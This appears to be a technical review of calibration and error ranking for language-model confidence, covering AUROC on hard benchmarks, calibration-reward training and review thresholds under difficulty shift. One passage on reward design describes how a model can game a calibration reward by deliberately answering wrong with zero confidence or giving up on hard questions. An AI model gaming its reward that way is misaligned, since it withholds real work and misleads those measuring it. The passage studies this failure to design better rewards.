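The AIME column needs even more caution. GPT-OSS-20B got about 96% of the problems right, so AIME was no harder for it than GSM8K. Its AUROC of 0.576 depends on two or three wrong answers and had a standard deviation of 0.21 across repeated draws of its responses. The model made about one error with a majority vote over eight samples, so the 0.924 for agreement means very little.

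Del and colleagues redrew the responses but not the questions, so even the better figures are less certain than they look. In the earlier example with normal distributions, if the true AUROC is 0.75, the 95% margin from the choice of questions is roughly ±0.07 with 130 right and 68 wrong answers, which is about what GPQA gives. With 58 right and 2 wrong, it is ±0.34. Most of the differences between GPQA and the two large mathematics sets could therefore be due to chance.

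Strong models often make too few errors for a reliable AUROC estimate. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) gives an AUROC only where a model has at least five right and five wrong answers, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few errors on one exam to qualify. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model's stated confidence on TriviaQA, but from 99 questions and nine errors. On very hard sets, right answers are scarce instead, and the conjecture study's AUROC of 0.714 rests on nine successes.

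Agreement was the more robust signal on AIME, where it clearly beat stated confidence for Qwen3-30B. Agreement did worst for the same model on GSM8K, probably because the samples nearly always agreed there, even on wrong answers. The two signals work best together. On GPQA, averaging them gave a mean AUROC of 0.803 from two samples, compared with 0.746 for one stated confidence and 0.754 for agreement among eight samples. Averaging the stated confidences of eight samples did about as well, at 0.808, but each extra sample requires another long chain of reasoning.

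### Does ranking weaken when calibration does?

Del and colleagues do not report calibration. Tao and colleagues report both calibration and AUROC, on fact sets with thousands of questions. The table shows how AUROC changed from NQ-Open to the harder SimpleQA. Their version of sample agreement groups answers by meaning, so different wordings of one answer count as the same.

| Model | Stated | Token-level | P(True) | Sample agreement |
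|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.74 → 0.81 | – | – | 0.71 → 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.68 → 0.78 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.63 → 0.53 | 0.68 → 0.78 | 0.66 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.73 → 0.56 | 0.73 → 0.75 |

Sample agreement ranked answers at least as well on SimpleQA as on easier questions for every model. P(True) ranked them less well for all three models with P(True) scores. Stated confidence ranked them better for three models but much worse for Qwen3-235B, where it was little better than guessing.

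Calibration can evidently get much worse on harder questions while confidence still ranks correct answers above wrong ones about as well. In nine of these 14 comparisons, calibration error rose by about 0.1 or more on the harder set. Among those nine, AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in only one, P(True) for Qwen3-8B. It rose by more than 0.05 in two and changed by less in the other six.

The scoring method may inflate AUROC on the harder set. Tao and colleagues count a declined question as an answer with zero confidence. A refusal is never right, so each one adds an error at the bottom of the confidence ranking, where an error raises AUROC most. If a model declines more often on SimpleQA, its AUROC there goes up even if its confidence ranks the answers it gives no better than before.

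In most of the earlier results, confidence still ranked errors on harder questions. Qwen3-8B's calibration error grew several-fold between MATH-500 and AIME 2025 while its AUROC held, and the fitted slopes for Llama-3.1-8B were nearly the same on GSM8K and GSM-Hard. The clearest exception was on the rarest diseases, where one model's token scores ranked wrong answers above right ones. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) also suggests that ranking is weaker on hard tasks. Across six pairings of model and task, stated confidence tended to rank answers better where accuracy was higher (rank correlation 0.71), but with only six points, chance could produce a correlation that strong (p = 0.11).

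How well confidence ranks errors seems to depend on subject matter at least as much as on difficulty. Among the non-mathematical science subjects of MMLU-Pro, the models in Del and colleagues' study were least accurate in engineering, at 71%, yet their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best there, with an AUROC of 0.79. In biology they were 88% accurate, but the AUROC was only 0.72.

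Calibration usually worsens on harder questions, but confidence only sometimes gets worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, depending on the model and the confidence signal. Most of the models tested are small or from 2025, so a team using a newer model would have to measure this on its own hard questions.

### What an ordinary AUROC costs

Even where confidence still ranks errors, it may not rank them well enough. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) surveyed published AUROC values and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. The average in one study was 0.79 across 30 model-task combinations. In another, AUROC was only 0.68 to 0.72 when GPT-4o mini wrote biographies, a task closer to long-tail facts.

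Some results fall below that range. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested six open reasoning models on nearly 52,000 questions in mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.603. The paper's best classifier trained to predict errors, which read the whole chain of reasoning, reached only 0.672.

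For small models, even a modest AUROC can overstate how well a confidence threshold would separate correct answers from errors. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68 that come entirely from the 3% to 13% of responses below maximum confidence. The rest all have the same score, so a threshold can't separate them.

Newer systems can do better. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) found AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.90 for six models on about 1,270 questions. But models with similar AUROCs could have different error rates above a 90% confidence threshold. Solar Decide, with an AUROC of 0.811, gave at least 90% confidence to 80% of its answers, and 10.8% of those were wrong. Kev 4B had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.784, but its error rate above the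 threshold was 3.0% because 16% of its answers reached that level of confidence.

Yona and colleagues also simulated how many right answers are lost when an imperfect confidence ranking is used to filter out errors. They generated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with overlapping confidence scores for right and wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.71. They then recalibrated the scores almost perfectly, so only the ranking limited the result. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

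The 5% in this simulation is a share of all questions, including those the model no longer answers. Of every 100 questions, the model answers 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly, so 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. Lowering that share to 5% would let through only about 3% of the right answers, given the score distributions that Yona and colleagues used. The 3% figure depends heavily on the shape of the distributions near the top of the scale, so real models could do much better or worse.

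Filtering out errors by confidence discards a larger share of the right answers when questions are hard, even if the ranking doesn't change. If the distributions and the AUROC of 0.71 stay the same but 70% of the answers are wrong instead of 25%, holding errors to 5% of all questions means discarding 78% of the right answers. Even then, 43% of the answers that pass are wrong.

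## Whether calibration training holds on harder questions

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence scores after training. Developers can also train the model itself to state better probabilities, usually through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and receives a reward for each attempt. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c$ be the stated confidence. Damani and colleagues proposed the reward

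$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

under the name RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The first term rewards a right answer, and the second is a squared-error penalty on the stated probability. With 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one costs 0.81.

### Why the honest probability earns the most

Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Its average reward is

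$$p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right] - (1-p)\,c^2 = p^2 - (p-c)^2$$

The confidence $c$ appears only in the last term, which costs nothing when $c = p$. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 90% | −0.27 |

Statisticians call a penalty a proper scoring rule if a model does best on average by stating its actual chance of being right. A model that states this chance, $p$, scores $p^2$ on average, so its score also rises when it gets more answers right.

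*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the balance between the correctness term and the calibration penalty matters. Without the correctness term, a model can avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, and a small Qwen model trained without that term got almost nothing right on any of four datasets. If the penalty is doubled, the expected reward for an attempt with probability $p$ of being right, honestly reported, is $p(2p-1)$. This is negative when $p$ is below 50%, so giving up earns a higher reward on hard questions. On questions with some of the source text removed, training with the doubled penalty gave 53% accuracy on the easy ones and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% when training for correctness alone. The effect was erratic, though,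 as accuracy hardly changed on one mathematics dataset and fell to zero on another.

### Why the guarantee stops at the training questions

The calculation treats $p$ as known. In practice, the model has to estimate $p$ from features of the question and its own answer, and its training reward is highest when its confidence matches the share of similar training answers that were right. On harder questions, answers with the same features may be right less often. In the earlier label-shift example, answers given with 95% confidence were right only 47.5% of the time on the hard set. A model that learned to give 95% confidence on the easy set would have received the highest possible reward in training, and it receives no reward afterwards that could correct its confidence.

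A model may not learn to state the best confidence even on the training questions. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states that value. Their training runs use eight attempts per question. If a model states 30% once in 1,000 answers, eight attempts will include that value less than 1% of the time, so the model will rarely learn that 30% would have earned a higher reward.

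### From mathematics to other subjects

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train a model to state its confidence before it reasons and again after it answers. The reward compares the first figure with the share of several attempts at the question that were right, and the second with whether that answer was right. They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had solved each problem at most 70% of the time, so the training set was not easy.

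The table gives results before and after this training, using the confidence stated after the answer. BigMathDigits contains new problems of the training kind.

| Model | Question set | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | BigMathDigits | 76% → 78% | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 |
| 7B | GPQA | 36% → 38% | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 63% → 63% | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 |
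| 7B | SimpleQA | 5% → 5% | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 |
| 30B | BigMathDigits | 75% → 82% | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| 30B | GPQA | 54% → 58% | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| 30B | TriviaQA | 53% → 57% | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| 30B | SimpleQA | 4% → 5% | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Calibration error fell in every row. AUROC rose clearly in every row except GPQA for the 7B model, where it barely changed. That model's Brier score on GPQA was 0.246 after training, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by stating 38% for every answer. Training lowered its confidence to about the right level but didn't make it better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

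Most of these comparisons change both subject and difficulty. TriviaQA and SimpleQA come closer to isolating difficulty, because both ask short factual questions and neither resembles the training problems. Assuming all of the calibration error was overconfidence, the 7B model's mean confidence fell by 13 points from TriviaQA to SimpleQA before training and by 37 points after it, while accuracy fell by 58 points both times. The slope β of confidence against accuracy therefore rose from 0.23 to 0.63. Before training, the 30B model was more confident on SimpleQA (at least 85%) than on TriviaQA (at most 82%). After training, its mean confidence on SimpleQA was at most 45%. Both models' confidence responded more to difficulty after training, but both were still far too confident on SimpleQA.

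Good calibration on the training subject did not predict good calibration elsewhere. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets of the two confidence statements, the 7B model was just as well calibrated on new mathematics problems, with an error of 0.024. But its error on SimpleQA was 0.529, compared with 0.296 with the original targets.

### Harder problems in the same subject

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same reward from a problem much like the team's. Suppose a user picks a threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and sees an answer only if its confidence $c$ is at least $t$. Showing a right answer earns 1, showing a wrong one earns −1, and withholding an answer earns $2t - 1$. Averaged over all thresholds, the reward is $2cz - c^2$, which equals $z - (c-z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a right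 answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Qwen3-4B was trained on competition mathematics and tested on AIME, BeyondAIME and SimpleQA. The 100 problems in BeyondAIME are at least as hard as the hardest in AIME. Calibration error was calculated using smoothing instead of bins.

| Question set | Accuracy | Calibration error (smoothed) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59% → 76% | 0.330 → 0.032 | 0.787 → 0.955 |
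| AIME 2025 | 47% → 62% | 0.450 → 0.077 | 0.836 → 0.951 |
| BeyondAIME | 29% → 40% | 0.632 → 0.177 | 0.715 → 0.902 |
| SimpleQA | 6% → 6% | 0.821 → 0.459 | 0.561 → 0.704 |

The three mathematics rows keep the subject fixed while the problems get harder. Assuming all of the calibration error was overconfidence, mean confidence before training was 92% on all three sets. After training, it was 79% on AIME 2024 and 57% on BeyondAIME, which gives a β of about 0.6. Calibration still got worse as the problems got harder, but much more slowly than accuracy fell, and the ranking stayed strong. This is good evidence that calibration training can carry over to harder mathematics. It doesn't show that training on easy problems would be enough, because the training problems were competition problems.

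On SimpleQA, both measures improved, but the model still had a mean confidence of at least 40% while getting 6% of the answers right. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge, but this result doesn't support so strong a claim. They also took confidence from the critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward during training. The critic was better calibrated than stated confidence on BeyondAIME (0.061). On SimpleQA, which covers a new subject, it was worse calibrated (0.665) but slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (AUROC 0.734).

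Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, keep confidence out of the reward. Their method, CoCal (companion confidence calibration), trains the main model only to answer correctly and uses the same attempts to train a small separate network to predict whether an answer is right. This companion network takes as input the main model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes internally for each token.

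They report mean confidence directly, so we can calculate β without assuming anything about the calibration error. The table compares three versions of Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Source of confidence | MATH-500: accuracy, mean confidence | AIME 2025: accuracy, mean confidence | β | AUROC, MATH-500 → AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, no calibration reward | 85%, 99.7% | 33%, 96% | 0.07 | 0.548 → 0.865 |
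| Stated, trained with RLCR | 86%, 91% | 28%, 33% | 1.00 | 0.797 → 0.965 |
| CoCal companion | 86%, 84% | 35%, 46% | 0.75 | 0.912 → 0.944 |

The RLCR-trained model's confidence fell as much as its accuracy, which is the ideal response to harder questions. But its accuracy, averaged over five mathematics sets, was 9.9 points lower than that of the model with the companion. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, so results on it are imprecise.

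Wang and colleagues got a much less favourable result from the same reward and the same base model. Accuracy fell by 39.1 points from MATH-500 to MinervaMath, but mean confidence fell by only 9.7, a β of 0.25. The choice of hard set probably explains much of the difference. AIME 2024 and MinervaMath were about equally hard for their model before training, and RLCR roughly halved the calibration error on both, to 0.197 on AIME and 0.231 on MinervaMath. But AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.94 on AIME and only from 0.61 to 0.62 on MinervaMath. A problem's difficulty may be easier to recognise on AIME, much as the margin made it easier to recognise in LifeEval.

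To widen the range of confidences a model tries, Wang and colleagues added a stage before reinforcement learning. The model learns from examples whose target confidence is halfway between its success rate on the question and the result of the particular attempt, with equal numbers of examples at each target value. On MinervaMath, this lowered the error after RLCR to 0.120 and raised AUROC to 0.73.

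### Changing the subject without raising the difficulty

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) comes closest to testing a change of subject alone. The study covers factual recall, logic and mathematics, and Kale sampled questions so that 35% to 65% of the answers in each set were right. Large differences in accuracy therefore cannot explain the results.

Kale trained a predictor on the hidden states of five open models after they had answered. Kale then trained a second predictor to reproduce the first one's output from hidden states recorded before the answer, which would let a team estimate confidence without generating an answer. With 500 training examples, the second predictor's calibration error averaged 0.19 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.27 on another dataset in the same domain. On datasets from other domains, it did substantially worse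 and had no consistent advantage over a simpler predictor trained directly on whether answers were correct, which Kale reports as a negative result.

Ni and colleagues moved CoCal from mathematics to five sets of factual questions, and its calibration held. The version whose targets included the success rate on each question had an average calibration error of 0.103 on mathematics and 0.104 on facts. Ranking got much worse, with AUROC falling from 0.896 to 0.726 for the version trained only on right and wrong answers. The critic had shown the opposite pattern. RLCR got worse on both measures, with an error of 0.354 and an AUROC of 0.666 on the factual sets.

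Unlike Kale's predictor, CoCal was given the finished answer, and it was trained on many more attempts. These differences may explain why it carried over. Using training data from different stages of the model's learning may also have helped. An otherwise identical network trained only on the final model's answers had an error of 0.176 and an AUROC of 0.667 on the factual questions.

### Training on easy questions only

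None of these studies trains a model with the squared-error reward on easy questions alone and then tests it on hard questions of the same kind. Kordi and colleagues ran that kind of test for accuracy and found that training on one level of difficulty helped less the further the test questions were from that level, whether easier or harder. Calibration might behave the same way, but they did not measure it.

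The closest test of calibration was accidental. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single answer, a confidence that reflected how often it was right across ten samples. Each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions was given a target confidence between 5% and 95%, based on how many of the ten samples were right. The preregistered plan kept only the 1,107 questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This also removed nearly all the hard questions, and 87% of the remaining examples had a target of 95%.

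Training on easy questions taught the model to state high confidence in almost every answer. On 1,000 new TriviaQA questions of mixed difficulty, it stated near-maximum confidence 98% of the time. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

A follow-up outside the preregistered plan put the other 893 questions back. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new TriviaQA questions and from 0.535 to 0.616 on MMLU, which the training had not included. But the model now used only two confidence values, 95% and 5%. Its answers were right 77% of the time at 95% confidence and 22% of the time at 5%. The model ranked its answers much better than before, but both confidence values were still off by about 17 points.

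This experiment trained the model to imitate examples, but the squared-error reward would also increase little when a model learns to separate right answers from wrong ones on easy questions. A model that states its overall accuracy $p$ on every answer receives an average reward of $p^2$, and one that separates right from wrong answers perfectly receives $p$. The maximum gain is therefore $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy but less than 0.05 at 95%.

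Training on too many low-confidence examples makes a model underconfident. In the extra stage that Wang and colleagues added, the target confidences averaged about 50%. After that stage alone, the model got 94.6% of GSM8K right, but its calibration error had risen from 0.034 to 0.306. Because its accuracy was so close to 100%, the highest possible confidence, the model must have been underconfident by at least 20 points. Reinforcement learning with RLCR then reduced the error to 0.028.

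## Review thresholds set on easier data

When questions get harder, the answers above a fixed review threshold become less reliable. In the earlier example, scores are normally distributed, centred on 1.5 for right answers and on 0 for wrong ones. On easy questions, where the model gets 90% right, answers with a score of 1.25 are right 95% of the time. Suppose the team passes every answer with at least that score.

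On easy questions, 55% of answers pass and 1.9% of those are wrong. The error rate is well below 5% because only answers exactly at the threshold are wrong that often, and most that pass have higher scores. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a threshold of 0.8 keeps the error rate among accepted answers below 0.2 when confidence is perfectly calibrated.

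If the ranking stays intact, the threshold passes the same share of right answers, and the same share of wrong answers, on hard questions as on easy ones. The ratio of right to wrong answers among those that pass therefore falls 21-fold, as it does among all answers. The table shows the effect of the same threshold on hard questions, where the model gets 30% right.

| Questions | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Coverage | Accepted error rate |
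|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 11% | 55% | 1.9% |
| Hard, ranking intact | 60% | 11% | 25% | 29% |
| Hard, right answers lose high scores | 23% | 11% | 14% | 52% |
| Hard, wrong answers gain high scores | 60% | 40% | 46% | 61% |

In the last two rows, the two centres are only 0.5 apart, and more than half of the answers that pass are wrong. Coverage falls only from 55% to 46% in the worst case, so it gives little warning.

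The team could raise the threshold until only 5% of accepted answers are wrong. At that error rate, 86% of answers to easy questions could pass, compared with only 2.5% of answers to hard questions with the ranking intact. With the weaker ranking, fewer than one answer in a trillion would pass, so an expert would have to check every answer.

### Thresholds moved to new questions

Research on this problem in question answering goes back to Kamath, Jia and Liang's *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They trained BERT, an early language model, to answer questions about passages from SQuAD, then mixed in questions from other datasets. Among answers with a score of 0.6, about 80% were right on SQuAD but only 45% on the other sets. Overall accuracy fell from 81% to an average of 39%. That fall alone would have lowered the 80% to about 37%, which is more than enough to explain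 the drop to 45%.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a separate calibrator to predict the model's errors, using marked answers from SQuAD and another dataset. They tested it on a mix of SQuAD and a third dataset. It could pass 56.1% of answers while keeping the passed answers 80% accurate, compared with 48.2% for the raw score and 53.7% for a calibrator trained on SQuAD alone. It had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from one dataset, so it seems to have helped mainly by telling familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

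Those figures show how many answers could pass with the best threshold for the test data. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) instead applied a threshold from one dataset to another without changing it. They recalibrated Qwen3-14B's P(True) on 500 TriviaQA questions and accepted answers that scored above 65%, which should keep the error rate among accepted answers below 35%. On new TriviaQA questions, 40.2% of answers passed and 23.0% of those were wrong. On NQ-Open, 21.2% passed and 63.2% of those were wrong.

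The ranking also weakened, with AUROC falling from 0.779 to 0.648. A copy of the model trained to judge answers ranked them better on both sets, but the error rate among its accepted answers still rose from 16.2% to 45.7%. These error rates are somewhat too high because the automatic marking rejected some valid answers.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a small classifier to predict from a 2-billion-parameter model's hidden states whether the model's answer was right. The classifier's ranking of answers carried over to new datasets better than its threshold did. The model got 81% right on the original datasets and 65% on six new ones. The classifier's AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, but at the same threshold the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5% to 12%. The model's lower accuracy alone would account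 for a rise to 11%.

Choosing a new threshold restored the 5% error rate but greatly reduced coverage, which was 20.7% on the new datasets compared with 62.1% on the original ones. The classifier still did far better than the seven other confidence scores tested, none of which could pass more than 0.4% of the new answers at that error rate.

Thresholds sometimes still work when the dataset changes. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on LongFact, a test of long factual answers, and applied them to a similar test called FactScore. Error rates stayed broadly in line with their targets, especially the stricter targets. By contrast, *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes a small model that made errors in about 95% of sentences from an unfamiliar field. No threshold could help, because there was no low-risk group of answers to accept.

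### A 10% error target on harder questions

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested changes in difficulty directly. They gave three small models multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge and used the probability of the chosen option as the confidence score. In each of 500 trials, they randomly split the questions in half. They used the first half to find the loosest threshold that gave them 95% confidence of an error rate below 10%, then applied it to the second half.

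When the questions used to set the threshold were as hard as those it was applied to, the error rate among accepted answers averaged 5% to 7%, and coverage was 84.9% for Qwen3-4B, 69.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 29.4% for Gemma-3-4B. The researchers then set the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and applied it to a mix that was half hard and 17% easy. The table shows the share of trials in which the error rate among accepted answers exceeded 10%.

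| Model | Same difficulty | Harder mix, difficulty from the model's own score | Harder mix, difficulty from another model | Same mix as previous column, a threshold per difficulty group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 39% | 7% |

The second column of results has the circularity described at the start. Using another model's score avoids this, but 31% to 39% of trials still missed the target. Many of these misses were probably small. In the version based on Qwen's own score, for example, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials but averaged 9.9%.

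A complete change from easy to hard questions had a larger effect. Difficulty was again determined using another model. When the threshold was set only on easy questions, 23.3% of Qwen's accepted answers to hard questions were wrong, more than twice the target rate. A threshold set on hard questions accepted none of Qwen's answers to easy questions, although more than 99% of them were correct.

Salem and colleagues propose setting one threshold for all questions and another for each difficulty group, with a stricter statistical test so that all the guarantees hold at once. When both halves were equally hard, this kept the error rate below 10% in every trial for Qwen and Llama, but coverage fell to about 48% for both models.

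To find out whether the separate thresholds or the lower coverage reduced failures, the researchers compared the group method with a single threshold that passed the same number of answers. A trial failed if error exceeded 10% in the worst difficulty group. The two methods did about equally well in five of six comparisons, failing in 1.0% to 2.4% of trials. In the sixth, Gemma on the harder mix, the single threshold failed in 8.6% of trials and the group method in 5.4%. At its usual, higher coverage, a single threshold failed in 70% to 96% of trials.

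Most of the improvement therefore came from passing fewer answers. The method's practical advantage is that it finds a safe coverage by itself, whereas the single threshold in this comparison was set to match the coverage the method had found. The result may also depend on the choice of groups. The standard groups are ranges of the same score that the thresholds apply to, which leaves separate thresholds little room to differ from a single one. Separate thresholds might help more with groups based on subject or source.

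Changing only the prompt could also make a threshold unreliable. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen to reason step by step, the error rate among accepted answers rose to 20.3% at the old threshold. A new threshold lowered it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. For Llama and Gemma, the same prompt change lowered the error rate to below 5%.

### What each remedy needs

The team in the example has four main options besides sending every hard answer to an expert. The table shows how each would work on hard questions. The first two still require 95% confidence after recalibration, and the third aims for a 5% accepted error rate in each group. The results for weaker ranking are the same whether right answers lose high scores or wrong answers gain them.

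| Remedy | Labels needed from hard questions | Ranking intact: coverage, accepted error rate | Weaker ranking: coverage, accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the intercept | A random sample | 1.2%, 3% | 0.4%, 35% |
| Refit the whole curve | A larger sample with many high-confidence answers | 1.2%, 3% | Almost nothing passes |
| Set a threshold for each difficulty group | Enough high-confidence answers in every group | 2.5%, 5% | Almost nothing passes |
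| Review the least confident 45% | None | 55%, 51% | 55%, 63% |

Of the fixes that use labels, refitting the intercept needs the fewest. A random sample of 100 hard answers is enough to measure an accuracy of 30% to within about 9 points. If only the base rate has changed, answers that the corrected score puts at 95% are then right 92% to 97% of the time. But if the score ranks right answers above wrong ones less reliably on hard questions, the refit gives false reassurance, because very few answers pass the threshold and about a third of those are wrong.

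Refitting the whole curve also shows whether the ranking has weakened, because the slope falls if it has. But random samples contain few answers near the new threshold. Of 100 random hard answers, about 25 score above the old threshold and only one scores above the new one. The team therefore relies on the part of the curve that is extrapolated.

The curve also has to be refitted on questions like those it will be used on, as the transfer between GSM8K and GSM-Hard showed. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a recalibrated token-probability score that did worse than raw token probabilities when it was fitted on one mathematics dataset and applied to another.

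Separate thresholds for difficulty groups work well when the old data contain some hard questions and only the mix changes, as in Salem and colleagues' experiment. They also reveal problems that an average hides. With an equal mix of the easy and hard questions in the example, the error rate among answers accepted under the old threshold would be 10.5% overall, but 2% on easy questions and 29% on hard ones.

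The team must be able to assign each question to a group before anyone marks the answer, and human difficulty labels are often a poor guide to which questions are hard for models. If the new questions are harder than anything in the old data, thresholds from the old groups may also fail. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about a related method that sets a separate threshold for each class of answer. Unless researchers can justify a further assumption about how the data changed, they have to measure how reliable the old thresholds are on new data.

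Reviewing a fixed share of answers keeps the workload predictable but does not control errors. In the example, it does worse than keeping the old threshold, which sends more answers to review when scores fall. A fixed share passes 55% of answers however hard the questions are. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured the accuracy gained by setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions from geospatial image models. The gain shrank to zero as the images became more distorted, and turned negative for the most overconfident models.

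A team without labels from the hard questions has weaker options. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) suggests giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones. This can't work if the new questions look the same as the old ones but are harder to answer, as with questions about obscure facts.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested both kinds of change on a system that sorts customer requests. When more requests fell outside its categories, the accuracy of accepted decisions dropped to 75.3%. Reweighting with the true shares restored it to 93.5%, with coverage of 45.5%. When the right answers changed but the requests looked the same, there was no difference in the requests for reweighting to correct. With new labels, restoring accuracy after a 5% change roughly halved coverage, and no threshold met the target after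 a 10% change.

Researchers can also use labels from other unfamiliar datasets, as Kamath and colleagues did. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained an error predictor on familiar data and two unfamiliar datasets, then set a threshold for a 10% error rate. On other kinds of unfamiliar data, the error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. When they used the model's highest option probability as the score instead and set the threshold the same way, the error rate exceeded 10% in 5 to 15 tests.

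Saeed and colleagues deliberately excluded from the predictor any measure of how unusual an input looks. They point out that the model answers some knowledge questions wrongly with high confidence even though those questions resemble familiar data.

### How many labelled answers are enough

Suppose that the team wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of accepted answers are wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of finding no mistakes among $n$ randomly chosen accepted answers would be $0.9^n$. The smallest sample for which this is at most 5% satisfies

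$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} = 28.4$$

The team therefore needs at least 29 accepted answers, all marked right. If one is wrong, it needs 46, and if two are wrong, it needs 61. For a 5% target, it needs at least 59 answers, all marked right.

These are minimums, and a good threshold will often fail such a small test. If the true error rate is 5%, 29 answers in a row will all be right only 23% of the time. Priye and colleagues calculated that an 80% chance of passing takes 179 accepted answers. If fifty groups must all meet the target at once, it takes 450 in each group, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate in each group is 9%, just below the target, it takes 13,407 per group.

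Salem and colleagues' results show the same minimum in practice. They set Llama's threshold for ARC-Challenge using different numbers of labelled ARC-Challenge answers. With 25 labels, they could not certify any threshold. Coverage was 27.7% with 50 labels, 55.9% with 100 and 70.4% with 500. Adding labelled answers from the harder MMLU-Pro helped when there were 50 or fewer ARC labels. With 500 ARC labels, it lowered coverage to 41.7% because the harder questions made the threshold too strict.

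Only accepted answers count towards these totals, so a random sample of hard questions has to be large. In the example with the ranking intact, the threshold with a true error rate of 5% passes 2.5% of hard answers, so finding 179 that pass takes about 7,300 answers. The model can produce and score all of these, but experts need to mark only the 179 that pass.

A team with far fewer labels than it needs to certify a threshold can still check it for a large failure. If the true error rate were 10%, 5 or more mistakes among 20 accepted answers would occur only 4% of the time. The old threshold in the example, which has a 29% error rate on hard questions, would produce that many mistakes 74% of the time.

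Choosing a threshold and certifying it on the same labels is risky because a team that tries many thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes will tend to keep one that passed by luck. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct an example in which such a rule exceeds its error target even though the questions have not changed.

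This may partly explain why Salem and colleagues' thresholds exceeded the target in 9% to 11% of trials, rather than the intended limit of 5%, even when difficulty did not change. Their rule chose the loosest of 100 candidates. Saeed and colleagues propose candidate thresholds on one half of their labelled data and test them on the other half, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first failure.

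### Which answers experts should mark

In normal operation, experts review only the answers below the threshold, so the team has no direct evidence of the error rate among accepted answers. A curve fitted to the reviewed answers may look reasonable and still miss a group of confident errors, such as wrong answers that name a familiar person or place. The team therefore needs to label a random sample of the accepted answers as well.

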